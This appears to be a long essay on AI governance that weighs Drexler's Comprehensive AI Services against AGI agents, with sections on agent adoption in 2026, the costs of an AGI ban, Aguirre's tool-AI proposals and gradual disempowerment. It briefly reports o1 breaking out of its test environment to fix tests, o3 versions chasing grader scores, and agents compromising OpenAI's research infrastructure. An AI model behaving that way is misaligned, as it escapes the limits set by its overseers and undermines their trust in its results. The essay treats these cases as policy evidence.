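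Branwen's more serious challenge to Drexler is that an algorithm can do more as it controls more layers, from its own settings to the outside world. In CAIS, separate services gather data, design networks and run the finished products. A single system in charge of all these layers could detect that a product keeps failing, identify the training data that would help and collect it. Separate services could do the same by passing messages to each other, perhaps more slowly. Neither Drexler nor Branwen measured how much slower or more expensive this would be.

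### Later objections

Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, wrote that if services are less effective than an AGI agent, people will eventually feel pressure to build the agent, and that he did not understand why Drexler disagreed. They disagreed partly because Alexander pictured weaker services than Drexler did. In Alexander's version, AI produces plans for people to carry out, and automating all AI research would be an odd project that was nobody's first choice. In Drexler's version, services can act, and automated research is the main source of progress.

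Alexander's question about training is harder to answer. The cheapest way to give AI broad common sense might be to let it train itself in simulated worlds, where it could develop drives like an agent's that its designers might not recognise. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, so engineers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

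If that is right, developers' choices matter less, because they may not get the kind of system they choose. The late versions of o3 that aimed for a high score from their grader are some evidence for this view, though a high score on the current task is still a bounded aim.

Ordinary commercial incentives may be a bigger problem. *Delegated agents in practice* points out that Drexler's report does not cover software companies' incentives to personalise their services. An assistant that remembers years of a customer's work is more useful than one that starts afresh each day, and a customer who switches to a competitor loses that history. The customer and the company therefore both have reasons to drop the limits on memory and duration that Drexler suggested, even if neither wants an AGI agent.

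A planning service could also recommend using an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a client who asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The most capable of those resources may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The client can refuse, but only by rejecting the highest-scoring plan. Competition between several planning services would not necessarily help, since they might all recommend the same thing.

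### What people used agents for

By 2026 customers had largely chosen AI agents over AI that only advises. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes how people use Codex, an agent the company built for programming that many now use for other office work. In May 2026, about 70 per cent of individual users gave it at least one job that would take a person more than an hour, and about 26 per cent gave it one that would take more than eight hours. The number of individual users who were not software developers had grown 137-fold since August 2025.

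OpenAI's own staff changed just as quickly. In August 2025 the average employee still did most of their AI work in a chatbot, but by June 2026 Codex produced more than 85 per cent of their AI output, and even the lawyers and recruiters had switched. OpenAI sells Codex, and it had an AI model estimate the task lengths from a sample of 0.1 per cent of users, so the figures are rough. The trend is clear enough, and it supports Branwen's view that people want AI to do the work.

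CAIS leads to the same prediction. Someone who asks an agent to fix a program or prepare a spreadsheet is requesting a bounded service, even if the job would take a person all day.

AI models can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. If the trend continues, late in 2027 a model could complete half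 of the tasks that take a skilled person 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

Estimates for long tasks are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the test tasks were that long, and METR often had to guess how long a person would take to complete them.

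A seven-week job with a brief and a deadline still fits part of Drexler's definition of a service, but no brief can cover every decision in seven weeks of work. The longer agents work between instructions, the more decisions they make themselves, even if nobody asks for an open-ended agent.

### How much direction people still give

OpenAI uses agents heavily in its own research but keeps people in charge. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They also still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release models.

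Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. This is weaker evidence of human control than it sounds, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while its code can take thousands of lines.

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). METR found a similar weakness in judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

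Benchmarks may also exaggerate how long agents can work unaided in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizons implied by benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

People therefore still make most of the important decisions, as section 27 predicts, but this hardly tests Drexler's reasoning. He expected people to keep strategic decisions even when AI could make them well, whereas in 2026 people often had to intervene because the agents would otherwise have failed. Testing his reasoning would require agents that are good at choosing research directions and a company whose progress depended on how fast its researchers approved those choices. OpenAI intends to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it will work under human supervision,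 as Drexler would expect, but such supervision has not yet slowed the company much.

The figures also do not measure demand for open-ended agents. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person, but did not assess whether the agent found its own next task or kept working indefinitely. Some buyers might want such an agent. For example, a shareholder might pay a great deal for a program that never stops looking for legal ways to increase a company's profit. Bounded services could do all of that work, but the shareholder would have to order each piece, and might pay to avoid that. Section 12 does not explain why nobody would buy such a program.

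Companies have also followed only part of Drexler's model. They sell help with bounded jobs, but the same general agents do very different jobs. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents to write software, monitor training runs and troubleshoot equipment, tasks Drexler had expected separate services to do. This fits Branwen's argument that a system is more useful when it can work across several layers, although people still connect the layers by deciding what the agents should do.

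### When a ban is cheap and when people need it

When campaigners use Drexler's argument to show that a ban on AGI agents would sacrifice little, they also weaken the case that the ban is needed.

| | If Drexler is right and AGI agents add little | If Drexler is wrong and AGI agents are better or cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Need for a ban | Lower, because most developers have little reason to build them | Higher, because competition pushes developers to build them |
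| Cost of a ban | Low, because services do the same work | Higher, because people lose work that services do less well or less cheaply |

A campaigner who argues that a ban on AGI agents would be both low-cost and badly needed has to explain why developers wouldn't choose services without one. Competition could be the reason, because it can magnify a small advantage. If an AGI agent does the same work for 5 per cent less than services, nearly every company might switch to agents to avoid being undercut. A ban would then change what the whole industry builds while raising costs by only about 5 per cent. Aguirre's remark about extra engineering effort fits this case, but the argument is much harder to make if AGI agents have a large advantage.

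OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives a small indication of what a developer loses by restricting a system. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent. Researchers moved to other models, and their extra use offset about 85 per cent of the decline. This shows that a company can quickly find other uses for its chips when it restricts one kind of system, but a week is too short to tell whether the substitute work was equally valuable.

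The low cost in the table also applies only to a ban on AGI agents. A ban that also covered superintelligent-level services would remove the substitute for those agents.

### People who would build AGI anyway

Weak demand might not be enough to prevent AGI. Drexler thought AGI would probably "be realized unless actively prevented", because many people want to fulfil an old dream whether or not it pays.

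This weakens the dilemma, because a ban could sacrifice little if most developers prefer services, and still be needed to stop the few who want agents. Suppose 50 groups could build an AGI agent. Even if almost all of them agreed with Drexler about the value of agents, each might have a 2 per cent chance of building one in a given year for reasons unrelated to profit. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so within the year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. With five such groups, it is about 10 per cent.

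A ban could therefore be necessary while sacrificing little of commercial value. It would be hardest to enforce against the people it was meant to stop. A company with no commercial reason to build an AGI agent will readily obey, but somebody pursuing a lifelong ambition may not. Drexler did not specify who should prevent this or how, and turned instead to AI-based defences. He still took the danger seriously years later. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a post in which he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

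Even if somebody will build agents, the order of development is still an open question. *LLMs as a planning overhang* also predicts that researchers will build them, because they love making things, and it considers speeding up work on agents while slowing down work on language models that help with planning. Agents would then arrive when there was less planning ability for them to exploit. Drexler wanted the opposite order, with highly capable services in place before any dangerous agent. The choice depends on whether defenders or a rogue agent would benefit more from the same services.

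Ambition and profit have also proved harder to separate than Drexler supposed. OpenAI says it works to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and it earns money from customers who want spreadsheets and working software. In September 2026 the company wrote that it did not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely, and that rapid self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue. Even so, customers who buy only bounded services can end up funding research towards AGI.

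### Opposite policies from the same preference

People who agree that AI should remain a tool can still disagree about what the law should be. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark wanted countries to forbid AGI while competing hard to build and use AI tools that meet national safety standards. He thought the United States and China would each have selfish reasons to stop their own companies from building something nobody could control, and that once both had done so, they would share an interest in stopping everyone else.

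In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, but they argue that controlling it requires no drastic intervention. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work.

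Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to slow AI down most where mistakes do the most harm. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn from unlimited crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the same gap between capability and reliability was holding back agents. Many of OpenAI's figures from 2026 still show that gap, although the tasks have become much longer.

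They think restrictions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. Their position resembles section 27 in expecting people and organisations to keep control. But they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, whereas Drexler planned for services that reach a superintelligent level.

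Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest when applied to AI companies themselves. They think most of the risk comes from using AI, not developing it, so they think the speed of research matters little. But an AI company can use new models for its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt them, and in July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent such a compromise or stop one reckless developer from building an AGI agent.

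Tegmark's policy deals with reckless developers but creates a different problem. Countries that race to build tools will make them more capable, more general and able to work longer without supervision, because customers want all three. Each improvement brings the tools closer to the AGI that the treaty forbids. Rivals would know that the country with the best tools could break the agreement fastest.

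## The promised benefits of tools and the dangers that remain

A country gives up less by banning AGI if the tools it keeps can do most of what people wanted AGI for. Aguirre believes they can, and writes in the chapter on tools in Keep The Future Human that tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". He says people would have to accept some drawbacks, including slower medical progress.

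### Why Aguirre expects to lose little

People have used only a small part of what existing AI can do. Aguirre quotes Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, as guessing that models of GPT-4's size, with further refinement, could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth. Webb may well be right, but a country could still grow faster with newer models, so his guess doesn't measure how much growth a ban on them would prevent.

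Aguirre also points out that many of the most capable AI systems are narrow. Programs that recognise speech, predict the behaviour of molecules or play games can outperform everybody at their one task, and most need little computing power. He would give such programs to people who already know the field. He argues that nuclear physics already has physicists, so better instruments would help it more than an artificial physicist would.

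He wants governments to pay for some of this, through a programme like the Apollo moon landings. It would fund AI for scientific research, security features in chips, proofs that an off-switch works, and the rewriting of existing software to make it verifiably secure.

A footnote in the same chapter weakens the case for narrow systems. Fairly small AI systems can drive a car reasonably well, but Aguirre thinks they need extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for public roads. If other dangerous jobs are like driving, narrow tools will be least adequate for the jobs where mistakes are most serious.

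### Proteins and olympiad problems

AlphaFold is the best example of what a narrow tool can do. In November 2020 it won an international contest in predicting protein structures, often coming close to the accuracy of laboratory methods that can take months or years. By July 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which biologists could look up in seconds. The biologists still chose what to study, as Aguirre recommends.

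DeepMind had unusually good conditions for predicting protein structures. Scientists had been collecting known structures in a public database since 1971, which gave DeepMind about 170,000 examples to learn from. That is more clean data than most questions in medicine have. Experimenters could also check the predictions.

In mathematics, specialised systems led at first, but general ones soon overtook them. In July 2024 DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

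A year later, a version of Gemini, Google's general model, solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI got the same score with an experimental general-purpose model. General models have since moved from contest problems to open research questions.

The comparison is imperfect because both years' results came from mixing general ability with specialised training. AlphaProof had trained on problems that a Gemini model translated for it, and DeepMind gave the 2025 model a collection of worked solutions and some advice on olympiad problems. This mixing is roughly what Aguirre expects companies to do under a cap on computing power.

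The 2025 result also fits Aguirre's idea of a tool better than it might seem to, because a model that writes a proof and stops is a passive question-answerer. He would allow such a model after registration and audits. Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use, but their limit on training would almost certainly rule out a new model of this size. The benefits of general models therefore support only proposals that allow large ones.

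Generality may help less in other fields than it does in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof quickly and wrong attempts hurt nobody. Testing a medical treatment takes longer, and failed attempts can hurt patients.

### The price of waiting

Keep The Future Human admits that without AGI, people would wait longer for a cure for every disease and for immortality, and calls this a "real cost". How much longer depends partly on what slows medicine down. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with four for finding it and eight for trials and approval. If tools halved the search, the drug would arrive after ten years, compared with eight if an AGI could find it instantly. The AGI's two-year advantage would grow if it could also predict which drugs will fail, since most drugs that enter trials fail. A narrow tool might eventually learn to make that prediction too.

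Aguirre mainly answers that people can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to build AGI. If AGI has an enormous benefit that tools cannot provide, people can get it later, once somebody knows how to build AGI safely, and "almost everyone" will still share in it. If they rush, they might lose everything. He adds that a medical breakthrough is of little use to a society that has collapsed or gone to war.

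The exceptions to "almost everyone" are the people who die during the wait. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people, or 0.75 per cent, die each year. If AGI would have saved all of them, a year's delay is worth it to people now alive only if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everybody by more than 0.75 percentage points. For the 20-year delay that Miotti and colleagues want, the reduction would have to exceed about 15 points.

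That calculation is deliberately generous to AGI because it assumes that AGI would end all deaths on its first day, which it would not. It also leaves out future generations, who would lose much more from extinction than from a delay. But Aguirre's asymmetry is not enough by itself. Someone who puts the total risk at 3 per cent could accept a wait of a few years and reasonably refuse one of 20, and someone who thinks nobody would learn anything about safety in the meantime has no reason to wait.

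### A scenario to 2035

Petrini and Erkers tried to describe a future with tool AI in enough detail for people to criticise it. Their Tool AI Pathway runs to 2035, and Foresight Institute published it as a starting point for testing ideas, not as a prediction or endorsement. Aguirre is one of the 13 contributors, along with the economist Anton Korinek and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

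In the scenario, developers choose to scale up tools. Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes these tools as often narrow in scope and able to speed up progress "without replacing human judgment". The scenario does not assume that the benefits spread by themselves. Poverty remains a problem, and national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens.

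Nearly every expert the writers interviewed preferred a future without AGI agents, at least in the near term, according to a passage a reader quoted under the Foresight Institute announcement. This surprised the reader, because only one of 39 people in a survey on the same forum had voted to ban AI agents. The survey question implied a permanent ban, which explains some of the difference. It is also easier to like such a future than to support the law that might be needed to bring it about.

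The scenario comes with questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether and when its main milestones will be reached. The eight people who wrote the best comments shared a $5,000 prize in a competition that ended in November 2025, but anyone can still submit forecasts until 2030. That deadline leaves the second half of the scenario largely untested. The forecasts also cannot easily show whether tools are an adequate substitute for AGI, because a milestone reached on time with tools might have been reached years earlier without the restrictions.

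Erkers seems to have accepted that tool AI involves a trade-off between safety and speed, which she discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). She also considered combining tool AI with the project's other scenario, in which many separate groups develop technology and put defence first.

### Drexler's larger promise

Drexler promised more than Aguirre or the Pathway, because the AI services he described would eventually reach a superintelligent level in every field. Aguirre wants AI to bring out the talents of millions of human researchers, whereas Drexler expected machines to do most of the basic research. If people still supply the ideas, research can only advance as fast as they come up with them.

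Campaigners who would forbid superintelligent-level services therefore cannot quote Drexler on the benefits while ignoring the rest of his model. They can still argue that lesser tools would do a great deal of good, as AlphaFold has, but they need their own evidence for how much. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration* says that trustworthy and controllable tools will help to create "unprecedented health and prosperity". That is plausible, because even moderate progress would raise both above past levels, but it doesn't show how much more health and prosperity people would miss by stopping at such tools.

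### Dangers on both lists

Drexler and Aguirre both think people would still face risks after avoiding a rogue superintelligence. Drexler's section 14 is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks", and Aguirre answers his own question about whether people can manage tools with "a clear...maybe".

Both expect AI to help people who intend harm. Aguirre gives the example of chemical weapons. Today a would-be poisoner with enough money could hire chemists, but would have to find them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. AI could provide the same skill and follow instructions without being persuaded. Aguirre thinks better versions of existing safeguards may be enough for models that companies keep on their own servers. For models that anyone can download and alter, he wants restrictions like those on nuclear secrets.

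Drexler relied more on AI-enabled detection and defence. The two approaches are partly compatible, because Aguirre concedes in a footnote that any AI ability will probably spread eventually, and that people will then need strong defences they do not yet have. Restrictions on release give people time to build those defences. The remaining disagreement is over whether defenders will need superintelligent-level services to build them.

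People enjoy some services that harm them. Drexler expected AI services to have enormous scope "to please the people they harm", as addictive games already do, and thought the policy questions might have no good answer. Aguirre expects companies to generate entertainment for a single person and adjust it to that person's reactions. He also expects AI assistants to replace search engines, which would let the assistants' owners steer what people buy and believe. He proposes assistants with a legal duty to put their users first, as lawyers have towards their clients.

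Bounding a system's tasks may not protect people from this danger. A program that makes one irresistible video after another is narrow, and each video is a bounded task. The program could satisfy Drexler's definition of a service and fall well within Aguirre's limits while doing a lot of damage. Aguirre has since given the subject more weight. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools Not AI Replacements with Anthony Aguirre*, he discusses races for people's attention and emotional attachment alongside the race to superintelligence.

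Aguirre pays more attention to impersonation than Drexler does. AI can imitate a relative's voice for a scam, put a real person's face into pornography, or fill public debate with invented people. Aguirre would forbid AI to impersonate humans, make developers liable if their systems do it, and label the origin of recordings so that readers can trace a claim back to a camera. Swindlers using downloaded models would ignore such rules, though honest companies would comply.

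On jobs, Drexler noted only that one person's service can threaten another's employment, and that both may have legitimate interests. Aguirre cites modelling by Korinek and others in which automation raises wages up to a point and then destroys them. If AI does eight hours of the work on a ten-hour report, a consultant can produce five reports in the same time and may earn more, but if AI does all ten, nobody needs the consultant. Aguirre concludes that a ban on AGI would preserve the productivity gains without wiping out wages, though he still expects huge numbers of people to lose their jobs over several years and thinks some form of basic income or assets will probably be necessary.

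The modelling supports leaving some tasks to people, which a ban on AGI would not guarantee. Ten narrow tools that each do one hour of the consultant's work would eliminate the job as completely as one general agent. Drexler's services are meant to cover every task, so they promise more than Aguirre's tools but also pose a greater danger to wages. Aguirre's tools protect wages only while they leave some tasks to people, and customers will pay developers to automate those too.

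Aguirre's list omits two dangers from section 14. Services could help people build dangerous AGI agents, and a group of services could drift into behaving like such an agent. Aguirre leaves these out because he discusses what remains once the ban is in place. But good tools would also help somebody who wanted to break the ban, and as the tools improved, that person would need less help from other people.

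In March 2025, he also wrote that tools are probably manageable as long as they remain comparable in power to the most advanced systems of that time. He thought those systems understood what people wanted but could not plan elaborate deceptions. AI can now complete much longer tasks, so his tentative optimism does not automatically apply to the tools of December 2026.

### Concentrated power

Aguirre lists AI companies, governments and the AI systems themselves as groups that might end up with too much power. Closing the gates is meant to keep AI systems from doing so. It also rules out the machines that could most completely replace other people's labour, but it leaves companies and governments with very powerful tools.

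Aguirre doubts the common answer of publishing models for everyone to use. Apart from the problem of removable safeguards, he points out that free alternatives have not stopped Microsoft, Apple and Google from dominating operating systems. He prefers AI developed by public or non-profit bodies, payments to the people whose data trained the models, and a public fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays dividends, similar to the funds in the Pathway.

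In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence even if no company, government or machine set out to take it. Institutions look after people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Each time AI takes over some of this work, the institution has slightly less reason to care what people want.

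Losses of human influence over the economy, government and culture can reinforce one another. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated companies has less to fear from its voters and more from those companies. AI-made culture could then persuade people that the arrangement is fine, making it harder to organise against it. In the past, a society that adopted ideas ruinous to its people lost its workforce and declined. If machines do the work, that check disappears. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop this.

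A ban on superintelligence would rule out some of the most complete replacements for people, but tools could still begin to replace them. A city might use one program to assess benefits, another to plan its buses and a third to answer complaints. Each program could save money and work as advertised. After 20 years, the residents might find that no official understands how the city runs or has much need to listen to them.

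### A reply about who owns the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this but disputes the conclusion. It argues that workers may stop earning wages, but people will still own the companies and the machines, and AI can invest on their behalf. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could take more than half in tax. People with money would also still decide which films and ideas succeed, because they would be paying for them.

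According to the reply, the least plausible claim is that everyone would lose power. A few dozen people lead the most important governments and AI companies. If their AI advisers are honest, those people will learn that they are about to lose control, and such a small group should be able to agree to stop. The reply therefore classifies most of the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment as either failures of alignment or ways for a few people to gain power over the rest. It estimates that the remaining case, in which alignment succeeds and all humans lose power anyway, is about a tenth as likely as either.

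The point about ownership holds financially. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If AI triples the total and all 300 goes to owners, a 20 per cent tax would replace every lost wage. But owners who no longer need workers might not agree to pay it. Workers have often won concessions by threatening to strike, and they would no longer be able to do so. A public fund is therefore much easier to set up while owners still need most people's work.

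Most people would take little comfort from a few dozen others remaining in charge. The reply accepts this and counts extreme concentration of power as a serious risk. Its disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is partly about the word "alignment". If an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants, a world of aligned AI can still leave nearly everybody without influence. Defining alignment as serving humanity as a whole rules out that outcome, but then assuming alignment means assuming that most of the problem is already solved.

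The reply also suggests that people can respond as the trouble becomes visible, with help from AI, which they could not do in a sudden takeover. That is reassuring if they notice while votes and strikes still have some effect. The same author later describes a scenario in which they do not notice in time. About 20 leading AI companies compete, customers come to prefer flattering assistants, and people adopt beliefs that excuse whatever is profitable. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected.

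*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose power. This assumption needs some defence, because AI development depends on working power grids, chip factories and courts. If AI badly damaged the economy or the state, it might also slow its own progress, and the result could be a crisis that people notice.

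Aguirre's requirement that people make the key decisions addresses gradual disempowerment more directly than a limit on autonomy or computing power does. It would make the city keep officials who can decide who gets benefits and where the buses go. But officials can approve a program's recommendations for years without examining them, and requiring their signature by law is much easier than ensuring that they understand what they sign.
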